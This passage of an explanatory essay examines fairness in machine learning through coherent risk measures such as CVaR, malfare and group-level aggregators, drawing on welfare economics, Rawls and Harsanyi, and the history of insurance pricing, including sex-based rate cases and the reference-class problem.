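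Hashimoto and colleagues considered their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, since the people with the highest losses may not be those who have suffered historical discrimination. They also warned that mislabelled or malicious data can look just like data from a badly served minority. Later work confirms this second worry. *Contextures* (2025), a thesis-length study of representation learning, reports that training with either CVaR or a chi-squared objective was unstable on a data set with race and gender labels, and that removing high-loss examples drastically changed the results of both. But some of the removed examples were not errors, so cleaning the data this way could also remove the people the method should protect.

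Several successors narrow the set of possible groups. Adversarially reweighted learning trains a second network to choose the weights, and *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (2024) explains that this network has to find the badly served people from their features and labels. Blind Pareto Fairness protects every group above a chosen size while avoiding needless losses for the better-off. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) derives a relaxed form of CVaR, the tail average, from its objective. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that overall accuracy may drop. In the experiments of *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025), however, overall error stayed fairly stable, and the gains for the worst-served group levelled off once the robust part of the objective had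 a modest weight.

### What the axioms say about people

In finance the four axioms describe the reserve for a portfolio. When the losses fall on different people, they become moral claims:

| Axiom | Claim about a population |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If nobody has a higher loss under one model than under another, the first model can't score worse |
| Translation invariance | Adding the same loss to everyone raises the score by that loss |
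| Positive homogeneity | Doubling everyone's loss doubles the score |
| Subadditivity | If everyone bears the losses of two systems, the combined score is at most the sum of the separate scores |

Monotonicity is hard to reject, since it only stops a developer from preferring a model that harms some people and helps nobody. Translation invariance is easier to dispute, because it implies that the gap between losses of 1 and 3 adds as much to the score as the gap between 101 and 103. Someone who thinks a gap matters more or less when everyone's loss is high has to build that into the loss function.

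Under a subadditive risk measure, the combined score of two models is at most the sum of their separate scores, and it can be lower when they harm different people. Suppose that a bank's model and an insurer's model each give one person in ten a loss of 10 and everyone else 0. MaxVar, the expected loss of the worse-off of two random people, is 1.9 for each model. If both models harm the same people, who then each have a loss of 20, the combined score is 3.8, the full sum. If they harm different people, it is 3.6, although the average loss is 2 in both cases.

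Most of these measures are also law invariant, meaning that swapping two people's losses doesn't change the measured risk. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) adopt the same requirement, which they call symmetry. They also require that the choice between two options not depend on people who fare the same under both. Tail measures violate this second requirement.

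CVaR can rank two options differently depending on the loss of someone whom the choice doesn't affect. In a group of three people, option X gives persons 1 and 2 losses of 4 and 0, and option Y gives them losses of 3 and 2. Person 3 has the same loss under both. CVaR at τ = 2/3 is then the average of the two largest losses. If person 3's loss is 0, that average is 2 under X and 2.5 under Y, so X is better by this measure. If person 3's loss is 5, the average is 4.5 under X and 4 under Y, so Y is better.

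A defender of CVaR can reply that this is what giving priority to the worst-off means, because whether someone is among them depends on how others are doing. Heidari and colleagues instead raise each person's benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and average the results.

### From Harsanyi to Rawls

Fröhlich and Williamson interpret the fundamental function φ ethically. Its value φ(t) is the score when a share t of people suffer a harm of 1 and the rest suffer none. They associate the average with John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up everyone's utility, and the maximum with John Rawls.

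Because a loss of c for everyone always scores c, φ(t) is also the equal loss for all that is exactly as bad as a loss of 1 for a share t:

| Measure | One person in ten has a loss of 1 | One person in a million has a loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.10 | 0.000001 |
| MaxVar | 0.19 | 0.000002 |
| Half average, half CVaR at τ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.000003 |
| CVaR at τ = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.000005 |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 1.00 |

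Fröhlich and Williamson use mixtures like the one in the third row in their experiments, but with CVaR at τ = 0.3 and different weights. Unlike CVaR, such a mixture always changes when better-off people's losses change.

The last column shows how much the maximum differs from the other measures. A developer who minimises the maximum loss would impose a loss of 0.99 on a million people to save one of them from a loss of 1. Hashimoto and colleagues note that critics have objected to the extreme risk aversion in Rawls's theory. Heidari and colleagues give a milder example with benefits instead of losses. One model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Judging by the worst-off person favours the equal benefits, even though four people get between 0.1 and 0.5 less so that the fifth can get 0.02 more. Judging by the average over the worst-off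 share τ favours the unequal benefits for any τ above 0.24.

It is also doubtful that Rawls belongs at the maximum. His difference principle concerns the worst-off group in a society and how its institutions treat that group over a lifetime, not the unluckiest individual under one algorithm. The average over the worst-off tenth is arguably closer to it than the maximum. The labels help identify points on the scale, but Rawls's arguments don't automatically transfer to a loss function.

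### Is the tail fraction arbitrary?

The axioms give no reason to prefer τ = 0.2 to τ = 0.1, but the choice of τ can determine which model ranks higher. Models A and B swap ranks at τ = 0.6, so a developer who picks τ after seeing both can justify either one.

Using the average amounts to choosing τ = 1, so it doesn't avoid the problem of choosing τ. The choice doesn't affect the ranking when one model has the lower CVaR at every τ. It can also matter little in training. Hashimoto and colleagues found that their simulation gave much the same results for any assumed minority share below one half.

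When the choice of τ matters, the guarantee for unknown groups lets people debate it as the size of the smallest group that the developer promises to protect. Li and colleagues suggest basing τ on the size of a known group. For the warfarin model they use 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, and the guarantee also covers all other groups of that size.

They also turn the question round. The developer states the largest acceptable loss and reports the smallest group size for which the worst average stays within it. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness, and smaller is better:

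| Largest acceptable average loss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 40% | 20% |
| 3.0 | 50% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 67% | 80% |

With a limit of 3, model B is acceptable for every group of at least 40% of the population, and model A only for groups of at least 50%. Someone still has to choose the limit, and tightening it to 2.5 reverses the ranking. But a doctor or a patient can more easily say what loss is unacceptable than pick a value of τ.

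Small values of τ also have a practical drawback, because protecting very small groups can make a model's predictions uninformative for everyone. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* cites a proof that below a critical group size, the classifier that best protects unknown groups can give every class the same probability. The disease forecasts in the last section showed this effect when they reached 50% for every patient at τ = 0.2.

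### Why there is no neutral compromise

Suppose that two members of a hospital panel disagree. One wants the average and the other wants CVaR at τ = 0.2. Fröhlich and Williamson examine whether a formula could settle such disputes. They consider a broad class of combination rules, which mathematicians call interpolation functors, and prove that the combined measure's fundamental function is

$$\varphi(t) = c\big(\varphi_0(t), \varphi_1(t)\big)$$

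where φ₀ and φ₁ belong to the two members. The function c must never fall when either input rises, must double when both inputs double, and must satisfy c(1, 1) = 1. Many functions do:

| Share of people with a loss of 1 | Average | CVaR, τ = 0.2 | Smaller of the two | Geometric mean | Ordinary mean | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
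| 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

All four rules treat the two members alike, so requiring symmetry doesn't select one. The choice of rule affects decisions. Suppose the hospital can save a tenth of its patients from a loss of 1 by imposing a loss of 0.25 on everybody. It should do so under the ordinary mean, since 0.25 is less than 0.30, but not under the geometric mean.

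Fröhlich and Williamson show that there is as much freedom in choosing c as in choosing a measure. Every permitted c comes from a single function, ψ(x) = c(x, 1). As x increases, ψ(x) must never decrease and ψ(x)/x must never increase. Fundamental functions obey the same two conditions. The panel's disagreement about which measure to use has therefore become an equally wide disagreement about how to combine measures.

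Every compromise lies between the two members' scores, so it matches them wherever they are equal. For example, CVaR at τ = 0.2 and the maximum both give a score of 1 to a loss of 1 that falls on a fifth of the people or more, so every compromise between them does too. The theorem applies only to formulas, so a panel can still vote or bargain, and people may accept the outcome of a fair procedure even if no formula could have justified it.

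### Who should choose

The proposal leaves the choice of risk measure to the developer, along with the choice of loss function. Developers know how much data they have and which values of τ make training unstable. But they rarely bear the losses in the tail, and they benefit from choosing whichever measure makes their model look best.

A regulator can set one tail level τ for everybody, as the Basel Committee did when it fixed the tail at 2.5% for banks. This makes models comparable and stops developers from choosing τ afterwards. However, a bank regulator has an easier task because a bank's losses fall on one balance sheet. A single τ for hiring, medical and translation systems would be hard to defend.

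The people affected have the best claim to decide how much weight the worst outcomes deserve, but they will disagree, especially if some of them expect to be in the tail. Heidari and colleagues ask the developer to imagine being one of these people without knowing which. This removes the developer's self-interest but keeps the developer's attitude to risk. Their framework could allow for different attitudes among the people affected, but for simplicity they assume everyone has the same one.

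Splitting the decision seems more sensible than giving all of it to one party. Choosing the largest acceptable loss and the smallest group it applies to is a value judgement, which a regulator could make after consulting those affected. Whether a model can meet these limits, and how much worse off everyone else would be as a result, is a technical question for the developer to answer with evidence.

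### Publishing the whole curve

Fröhlich and Williamson propose that developers report a curve of CVaR at every τ instead of a single average. In their illustration, two samples of 500 simulated losses have almost the same average, but one comes from a distribution with much heavier tails. The two curves are close at τ = 1 and separate as τ shrinks.

Anyone with a published CVaR curve can calculate the law-invariant coherent measure that reflects their own values, without access to the model or the data, because all such measures are built from CVaRs. They can also recover the individual losses. For model B, multiplying τ by CVaR gives 0.4 at τ = 0.1 and 0.7 at τ = 0.2. Dividing the difference of 0.3 by the extra tenth of the population gives 3, the second-highest loss. Publishing the curve also makes it harder for a developer to hide large losses by choosing a favorable τ.

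Fröhlich and Williamson also consider the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a society distributes income. Applied to losses, it shows the share of the total that falls on the best-off part of the population. The eight best-off people bear 40% of the total loss under model A and 71% under model B, so B is more equal. But doubling every loss would leave the Lorenz curve unchanged even though everyone would be worse off, so they find CVaR curves more useful.

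The end of the curve near τ = 0 is estimated from very few cases, so a developer should publish error margins with it. Fröhlich and Williamson cut off some of their plots at the worst 2%. Even a perfectly measured curve doesn't show who is in the tail.

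## The case for weighting the worst-served groups

If most of the people with the largest losses belong to one ethnic group, many would regard that as a wrong in itself, apart from how large the losses are. Williamson and Menon therefore apply the risk measure to subgroup losses, the average losses of groups defined by a sensitive feature such as gender, instead of to individual losses.

### Mean plus deviation

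Williamson and Menon call a model perfectly fair if every group has the same subgroup loss. If a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, this means the groups have equal error rates, though their outcomes can still differ. A lender could refuse 30% of one group's applicants and 10% of another's and still be perfectly fair in this sense, if it is wrong equally often about both.

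A model that is wrong about 20% of everybody is perfectly fair too, so equality can't be the only goal. Exact equality on new data is also out of reach for a model trained on a finite sample. Williamson and Menon therefore minimise

$$E[L_S(f)] + \lambda\, D\big(L_S(f)\big)$$

where $L_S(f)$ is the subgroup loss of model f in the group of a randomly chosen person. The first term is the mean of the subgroup losses. D measures how far they are from being equal, for instance by their standard deviation, and λ sets how much that counts.

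Suppose that one group makes up 90% of the population and another 10%, and that a developer has two models:

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, majority (90%) | 5% | 8% |
| Error rate, minority (10%) | 20% | 9% |
| Mean | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| Standard deviation | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Mean + 0.2 × standard deviation | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Mean + 1 × standard deviation | 11.0% | 8.4% |

Among 1,000 people, G makes 45 mistakes about the majority and 20 about the minority, while H makes 72 and 9. Choosing H therefore means 11 fewer mistakes about the minority and 27 more about the majority. H has the better score once λ exceeds about 0.38.

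However, the standard deviation is a risky choice for D because it can violate monotonicity, as it did for insurance premiums. If both groups have an error rate of 5% and the minority's rate falls to 0, the score at λ = 1 rises from 5% to 6%, even though nobody is worse off.

### Axioms for a fair aggregator

Williamson and Menon define a fairness risk measure by seven axioms. Four are together equivalent to coherence, with convexity in place of subadditivity. The fifth is a technical continuity condition. The sixth, aversity, requires the score to exceed the mean whenever the subgroup losses differ, which rules out the ordinary average. The seventh is law invariance.

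The reasons they give concern groups rather than capital reserves. Adding the same amount to every group's loss leaves the unfairness unchanged, so translation invariance is appropriate. Without convexity, a developer could lower the score by dividing people into finer groups. Convexity and monotonicity together also keep a convex training problem convex. Law invariance applies to groups, not individuals, so the score depends on each group's loss and size but not on which group it is.

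Every fairness risk measure is therefore coherent, and each one equals the mean plus some deviation. Williamson and Menon use Rockafellar and Uryasev's theorem that this sum is monotonic exactly when the deviation never exceeds the distance from the mean to the worst group's loss. The standard deviation breaks this limit in the example where the minority's error rate fell to 0, because it is 1.5% and the distance is 0.5%. Williamson and Menon also exclude the standard deviation, but on the mistaken ground that it isn't convex.

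### CVaR across groups

Their main proposal is to use CVaR. With $p_s$ for the share of people in group s, the developer minimises

$$t + \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_s p_s\,\big(L_s(f)-t\big)_+$$

over the model f and the threshold t together. This is the formula for individuals with each person's loss replaced by the average of their group.

| τ | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 8.2% |
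| 0.3 | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 20.0% | 9.0% |

At τ = 0.5, the worst-served half of the population consists of the minority and four-ninths of the majority. The average over this half is (0.1 × 20 + 0.4 × 5)/0.5 = 8.0% for G and 8.2% for H, so G is still better. H is better for every τ below about 0.47. At τ = 0.1 or less, only the worst group counts. Williamson and Menon connect this end of the scale with Rawls, although Rawls identified the worst-off group by income, wealth and opportunities, not by gender or race.

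The size of a group limits how much protection it gets. Williamson and Menon allow the developer to replace the true shares $p_s$ with other weights, and their training formula gives every group the same weight. With equal weights, H has a better score than G at every τ, even at τ = 1 (8.5% against 12.5%). But equal weights bring back the problem that convexity was meant to prevent. If the developer splits G's majority into two halves, each with an error rate of 5%, G's score at τ = 0.5 falls from 20% to 15%, although nobody's errors have changed.

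### The original experiments

Williamson and Menon tested the equal-weight version on a small synthetic data set and on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Gender was the sensitive feature in Adult. They trained linear classifiers at nine values of τ, from 0.9 down to 0.1, and compared them with an ordinary support-vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, and a 2018 method by Donini and colleagues that limits the gap between groups directly.

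They repeated this over 100 random splits of the data into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They measured accuracy by the average of the error rates on the two classes, and unfairness by the gap between the groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model identifies. As τ fell, the gap shrank and the predictions got worse. They describe the trade-off as competitive with that of Donini and colleagues, but they show that comparison for only one split and report all results as graphs, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy is lost for a given reduction in the gap. With two equally weighted groups, the objective is the loss of the worse-served group whenever τ is 0.5 or less, so it was the same in five of the nine settings.

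In another test, the sensitive feature was a number that differed for nearly every person, so each person formed a separate group and the method became CVaR across individuals. The individual and group approaches are in this sense two ends of one scale, set by how finely the developer divides the population.

### Welfare and malfare

Heidari and colleagues instead start from welfare economics. They train a model to minimise the ordinary loss while keeping a measure of welfare at or above a set minimum. To compute welfare, they raise each person's benefit to a power and average the results. The method needs no group labels. They tested it on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica collected. They counted a benefit of 0 for someone wrongly denied the favourable prediction, 1 for a correct prediction and 1.5 for someone wrongly given the favourable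 one.

Raising the floor shrank the gaps between racial groups in both kinds of error rate, but it also lowered accuracy. The gaps shrank mostly because the model met the floor by giving the favourable prediction to more and more people, and the gap in wrongful denials disappeared once nobody was denied. In a second test, on neighbourhood crime data, the model met a high floor by adding a constant to every prediction. The gap between the average predictions for mostly white and other neighbourhoods first narrowed and then widened again, because adding the same amount to both averages can't close a gap between them. A lender that can't approve everybody would need a method that targets the groups.

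Benefits are also an awkward starting point when training produces losses. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, applies the axioms of welfare economics directly to the expected loss of each group, and calls the resulting measure of harm "malfare". The measures are power means:

$$M_p = \Big(\sum_s p_s L_s^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1$$

At p = 1 this is the average, and as p grows it approaches the worst group's loss. At p = 2 it is 7.9% for model G and 8.1% for model H, while at p = 3 it is 9.7% for G and 8.1% for H. The choice of p, like the choice of τ, can therefore change which model has the lower loss.

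Cousins shows that minimising malfare is not generally the same as turning the losses into benefits and maximising welfare. In the example, the minority's error rate under G is four times the majority's, 20% against 5%, but its accuracy is only about a sixth lower, 80% against 95%. Power means respond to ratios, so the inequality looks much smaller when the developer measures accuracy instead of error. The geometric mean of the accuracies, a standard welfare function, is 93.4% for G and 91.9% for H, which favours G. A loss with no upper limit, such as squared error, may have no suitable benefit function, because the welfare axioms require benefits that are never negative.

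The choice of zero point does not affect which model minimises CVaR, because CVaR is translation invariant. For example, minimising the average error rate of the worst-served half is the same as maximising its average accuracy. However, CVaR does not change when groups outside the tail improve, whereas a power mean with a finite p changes when any group's loss changes.

Cousins also proves that for many kinds of model, a sample of limited size is enough to come close to the lowest possible malfare, whichever malfare function the developer chose. This guarantee doesn't hold for some welfare functions, such as the geometric mean, because estimates of them are too unstable.

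### Risk measures for whole systems

Two groups can have equal error rates and still be treated very differently. Suppose a lender is wrong about 10% of applicants in each group, but all its mistakes in one group are wrongful refusals and all its mistakes in the other are loans that people fail to repay. The subgroup losses are equal, but only applicants in the first group are refused credit they deserve.

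One remedy is to compare groups separately within each true class, such as people who would repay. Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, borrow the idea from the study of systemic risk, the risk in systems made of many parts. They apply a coherent measure to the errors in each class, and then a second coherent measure to the results. They usually use the mean plus κ times the average amount by which losses exceed the mean, with κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 1 this is the Dutch measure. The measure is mild. It gives at most 7.85% for model G and 8.19% for model H, so a developer who applied it directly to those two groups would prefer G at any κ.

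They first tested it on images of handwritten digits, after giving 10% of the training images wrong labels. The risk-averse classifier did better than the standard one at every κ they report. When they removed 90% of the pixels instead, it did better at κ = 0.05, but the standard classifier did better when κ was high. In a comparison of ways to combine the classes, the second risk measure beat fixed weights in all 30 runs, with an average F1 score of 0.73 against 0.70. (The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's cases that a classifier finds with the share of its calls for that class that are right.)

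To test fairness, they used survey data on drug use by 1,885 people to predict whether each had used a drug in the past year. They measured the equal-opportunity ratio, the lowest share of actual positive cases identified in any group divided by the highest, so 1 means equality. They flipped the recorded gender in 20% of the training examples to imitate bad data. Over 20 runs, the ratio averaged 0.90 for their method, 0.87 for a rival robust method and 0.79 for a plain support-vector machine. The F1 scores were 0.81, 0.79 and 0.82 respectively. The gap between the two fair methods is small compared with the variation between runs.

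Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, tested a version with three levels: people within a group, groups within a class, and classes. They ran it 100 times on the Adult dataset and on US survey data about who has public health insurance. For the insurance data, they trained only on California and tested on eight states, including California.

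| Data | Groups | Plain support-vector machine | Covariance constraint | Three-level risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 (sex) | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Adult | 3 (race) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Insurance | 2 (sex) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insurance | 5 (race) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Insurance | 10 (sex and race) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The figures are equal-opportunity ratios. The covariance constraint is an older method that keeps a model's scores nearly uncorrelated with the sensitive feature. On Adult, the three-level method also had a higher F1 score than every baseline. On the insurance data, its average F1 score was almost the same as the plain classifier's, but the change differed considerably between states. In the ten-group test, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.65 in California and fell from 0.67 to 0.64 in Texas, with similar falls in Florida and Georgia.

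When Dentcheva and Tian varied the penalty at each level, the source of the gains depended on the data. On the Adult dataset, raising the penalty on gaps between groups from 0 to 1 raised the ratio for sex from 0.85 to 0.95. On the insurance data, the same change did almost nothing, and the gains came from the penalty on gaps between classes. Balancing the classes probably led the model to find more of the positive cases in every group, which by itself moves the ratio towards 1. If so, a developer could have gotten much of that improvement without knowing anybody's sex or race.

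Their gap measures also compare only true positive rates, so they don't show whether false positives are spread evenly across groups. Although the method can handle many classes, both 2026 tasks were yes-or-no questions. No experiment in either paper involved training a neural network.

### Who draws the groups

A developer's choice of groups can hide a gap in error rates. Suppose that a model makes no mistakes about young women or old men, but is wrong about 20% of young men and 20% of old women. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 10% for men, women, the young and the old, so the model looks perfectly fair when checked by sex or age alone. Dentcheva and Tian credit Kearns and colleagues with showing how severe this problem can be when developers check one feature at a time.

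Merging groups has a similar effect. Suppose the majority consists of two halves, and G's error rates on them are 2% and 8%, while H's is 8% on both. If the developer treats the halves as separate groups weighted by size, G's CVaR at τ = 0.5 rises from 8.0% to 10.4% and H's stays at 8.2%, so H now has the lower CVaR. With size weights, merging groups never raises the CVaR, so a developer who wants a low CVaR has a reason to draw the groups broadly.

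Williamson and Menon suggest crossing the sensitive features, so that young women, for example, form their own group. Two sexes, five races and six age bands would make sixty groups, so a test set of 5,000 people would contain an average of about 83 people per group. If a group has 50 positive cases and the model finds 80% of them, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by five or six percentage points. Dentcheva and Tian note that a published fairness ratio of 0.85 may reveal a serious violation if it comes from 10,000 people, but may be consistent with a perfectly fair model if it comes from 50.

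Small groups also cause problems in training. Cousins warns that a model can look fair on its training data but be unfair in use. In the ten-group insurance test, forcing the groups' true positive rates to be nearly equal in training gave a ratio of 0.53, below the plain classifier's 0.56. Dentcheva and Tian suspect that the method fitted chance differences in rates estimated from very few people.

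A regulator could set the list of groups in advance, which would at least stop developers from choosing groups to suit their model. For groups not on the list, the CVaR across individuals still gives an upper limit, but often a loose one.

### Unequal treatment within a group

The group approach averages everyone within a group, so a 5% error rate for the majority could mean that the same few people bear all the mistakes year after year. In a well-known objection to group fairness, Dwork and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that an employer could hire the same share of two groups by picking qualified people from one and unqualified people from the other. Requiring equal subgroup losses makes this harder, because each bad hire and each wrongly rejected candidate raises the second group's loss.

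Several models can have nearly the same accuracy and gaps between groups but disagree about particular people. Dentcheva and Tian describe a 2023 study by Long and colleagues, which found that fairness interventions can make this disagreement worse, so a person's result may flip when the developer retrains the model with a different random seed.

The natural response is to apply a risk measure inside each group too, as the three-level method does. Dentcheva and Tian measured the effect with an index of how unequal scores are within groups, where a wrongly denied person scores 0, a correctly predicted person 1 and a wrongly favoured person 2. Compared with the plain classifier, their method reduced this inequality by about 3% to 6% on Adult and by 10% or 11% on the insurance data. Every method that constrained the gap between groups slightly increased the inequality within them. The index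 describes the results of only one trained model, so it can't be used to identify people whose results would change after retraining.

### Many models at once

People deal with many models, and their combined effect can be unfair even when each model is fair. Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse 10% of the creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. In the first group, the banks' mistakes are independent, so 1% of creditworthy applicants are refused by both. In the second group, both banks rely on the same faulty credit files and refuse the same 10%. Creditworthy applicants in the second group are ten times as likely to be unable to borrow from either bank, although each bank wrongly refuses the same share of both groups.

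Coherence offers a partial answer. Group averages add up when losses do, so if everybody faces the same models and each model gives the groups equal average losses, the groups' average totals are also equal. If the models aren't perfectly fair, subadditivity guarantees that the combined score is at most the sum of the separate scores. This guarantee doesn't cover the bank example, because being refused twice is much more than twice as bad as being refused once.

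A system with equal error rates can also harm one group more than another if that group uses it more often. If an identity check is wrong 5% of the time for everyone, but people in one group go through it ten times a year and people in another only once, the first group will average 0.5 mistakes per person each year and the second 0.05. A developer who measures the loss per decision will find no difference between the groups.

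Requiring every model to be fair can also be stricter than necessary, since one model's extra errors for women may offset another's extra errors for men. In all these cases, the important quantity is the total harm each person receives over a period from all the models they encounter. A regulator with access to several firms' records could compute it and apply a risk measure to the group totals, but no single developer has the data.

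## Whether any aggregate can speak for an individual

It isn't obvious what an average or a tail measure means for any one person. In *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, Fröhlich and Williamson approach the problem through the history of insurance, where people have long argued over whether a policyholder is a member of a pool or someone with their own risk.

### Three ways to share losses

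Suppose an insurer covers 100 drivers whose claims average 200 a year. It could set premiums in three ways:

| Drivers | Average claims | Same premium for all | Premium by area | Premium by driving record and area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fast city drivers | 700 | 200 | 300 | 700 |
| 40 careful city drivers | 200 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| 10 fast country drivers | 300 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 40 careful country drivers | 50 | 200 | 100 | 50 |

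The insurer collects 20,000 each time. What changes is who pays for whom.

Charging everyone the same expresses solidarity, which Fröhlich and Williamson associate with the welfare state. Nineteenth-century liberal thought treated an accident as somebody's fault, and a trial decided whose. Between about 1870 and 1910, industrialisation brought a sharp rise in workplace accidents. The totals were regular enough to plan for, but nobody could predict which worker would be hurt. Since everyone was equally ignorant of whether they would be, equal contributions seemed fair. François Ewald, a historian of the welfare state, concluded that strictly speaking "there is no such thing as an individual risk".

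Charging by area is an example of actuarial fairness, the principle that each person pays according to their own expected loss. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the principle its modern form in 1963. In practice, insurers sorted people into classes and charged each person their class's average expected loss, so a careful city driver in the table pays three times as much as a fast country driver, even though the country driver costs the insurer more.

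Competition pushes insurers towards finer classes, because an insurer that uses them attracts the lowest-risk customers (Barry and Charpentier, 2022, *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*). If one company charges all 100 drivers 200 each and a rival charges country drivers 100, the country drivers leave, and the first company collects 200 each from city drivers who cost it 300 each.

Accurate class averages can also be used to justify injustice. Barry and Charpentier describe how Massachusetts banned race-based life insurance rates in 1884. In 1896, with the support of the insurer Prudential, Frederick Hoffman published a book that used the higher death rate of black Americans to argue that equal insurance rates were unfair to white customers. He concluded that insurers could comply with the law only by refusing to insure black people. He attributed the higher death rate to race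 itself, where others would have looked for social causes.

### Court cases against sex-based rates

In 1975 Nathalie Norris, an Arizona state employee, joined a retirement plan that took $199.50 a month from her salary. The insurance companies the state had chosen used separate mortality tables for men and women and ignored all other differences between people of the same age, such as smoking or medical history. Education Week (1983) reported that she would receive $320 a month for life, while a man who invested the same amount would receive $354. Women live longer on average, so the two pensions had roughly the same expected value.

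In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), five of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that a retirement plan that paid women less than men for the same contributions broke the federal ban on sex discrimination in employment. They wrote that even a "true generalization" about women as a class could not justify paying an individual woman less. The Court had already ruled in *Manhart* (1978) that an employer couldn't make women contribute more for the same pension. The 1983 ruling covered only benefits from later contributions, and it left insurers free to use sex-based tables on the open market. Powell (1983), in *Justice Powell, Dissenting, Arizona Governing Comm. V. Norris*, warned that employers might have to stop offering life annuities.

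The US Supreme Court insisted that employers treat people as individuals, but its remedy put Norris in a larger pool. A table that ignores sex gives her the average for everyone her age, which is no more personal than the average for women her age. The Court had acknowledged in *Manhart* that group insurance commonly treats different classes of risk as though they were the same, and that people don't consider this unfair.

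The European case reached a similar result by another route. A 2004 directive required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums for new contracts from 21 December 2007 (European Commission, *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance*, 2011). But it let member states exempt insurers if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Two individuals and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the Belgian exemption (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU* case summary). The Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) struck down the directive's provision for exemptions, with effect from 21 December 2012, because it had no time limit.

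The ban didn't remove every difference in premiums between the sexes, because insurers may still use real risk factors that are correlated with sex. If men tend to drive more powerful cars, for example, a premium based on engine power will still be higher for men on average. *Fairness and Risk* (Baumann and Loi, 2023) cites a report that the ban raised premiums for everyone. Pooling alone can't explain this, because charging more to the sex that used to pay less should allow insurers to charge the other less. Insurers may have added a margin because they no longer knew what mix of customers to expect.

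### Personalised prices

The American campaign against sex-based rates asked insurers to assess each person more closely, and insurers adopted the idea. A device in a car can report how someone drives, and a fitness tracker can earn its wearer a discount on health insurance. Fröhlich and Williamson call the limit of this trend perfect actuarial fairness, in which every person would be a class of one. Barry and Charpentier found in 2022 that such products had hardly gone beyond pilots.

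Supporters of personalised pricing say that people should pay for what they control. Deciding what they control is a moral judgement, as Fröhlich and Williamson show with smoking. Insurers knew by the 1960s that smokers died much younger, but most began to charge them more only in the 1980s, once smoking was less socially acceptable. Some countries now restrict the use of genetic information because nobody chooses their genes, yet a person's genes may make it harder to give up smoking.

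Personalisation also changes what insurance does. Barry and Charpentier split the variance of the loss L into two parts, where Θ stands for everything that determines a person's risk:

$$\mathrm{Var}(L) = E[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid\Theta)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[L\mid\Theta])$$

People's losses differ partly through luck, which the insurer absorbs, and partly because their expected losses differ, which policyholders bear through different premiums. Sharing the cost of luck among people with the same risk is called chance solidarity, and having low-risk people subsidise high-risk people is called risk solidarity. Perfect actuarial fairness keeps only chance solidarity. If an insurer could predict every claim, there would be no luck left to share, and each person would pay for their own losses in advance.

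### The reference-class problem

Personalised pricing assumes that each person has a true risk for the insurer to find. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that Maria, who is 24, will make a claim next year:

| Class that includes Maria | Drivers | Share who claimed last year |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| Drivers aged 24 | 20,000 | 9% |
| Women aged 24 | 10,000 | 7% |
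| Women aged 24 in her town | 150 | 10% |
| Those who also drive her model of car | 2 | 50% |
| Maria alone | 1 | 0% |

All six figures are correct, and Maria belongs to all six classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. A large class leaves out facts about her that matter, and a small one contains too few people to give a reliable rate. The legal scholar Kenneth Abraham, whom Fröhlich and Williamson quote, concluded that in insurance "no one has a true expected loss".

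A machine learning model that estimates Maria's risk from 500 features still learns from other people's claims, and the developer's choice of features and model determines which people count as similar to her. Fröhlich and Williamson call these people a hidden collective. Women could see that insurers had classed them by sex and could organise against it, but Maria can't easily find out whom a neural network has grouped her with.

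Baumann and Loi hold that each person's risk is well defined but that no one can measure it, because an insurer sees only whether the accident happened. Fröhlich and Williamson go further and argue that individual probability has no sound conceptual basis, since frequencies belong to classes rather than individuals. They also reject subjective probabilities as a basis for decisions that affect people's welfare.

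The strong form is open to dispute. Someone who thinks chances are physical features of the world, as many physicists do of radioactive decay, can say Maria has a definite risk that depends on all her circumstances. But those circumstances might largely determine whether she will crash, in which case her true risk is close to 0 or 1 and an insurer has little uncertainty to pool. On either view, nobody can check a 7% forecast against Maria's single outcome. Several years of her driving would give a frequency, but she would be older and more experienced by the end, so the frequency would describe another reference class, made up of those years.

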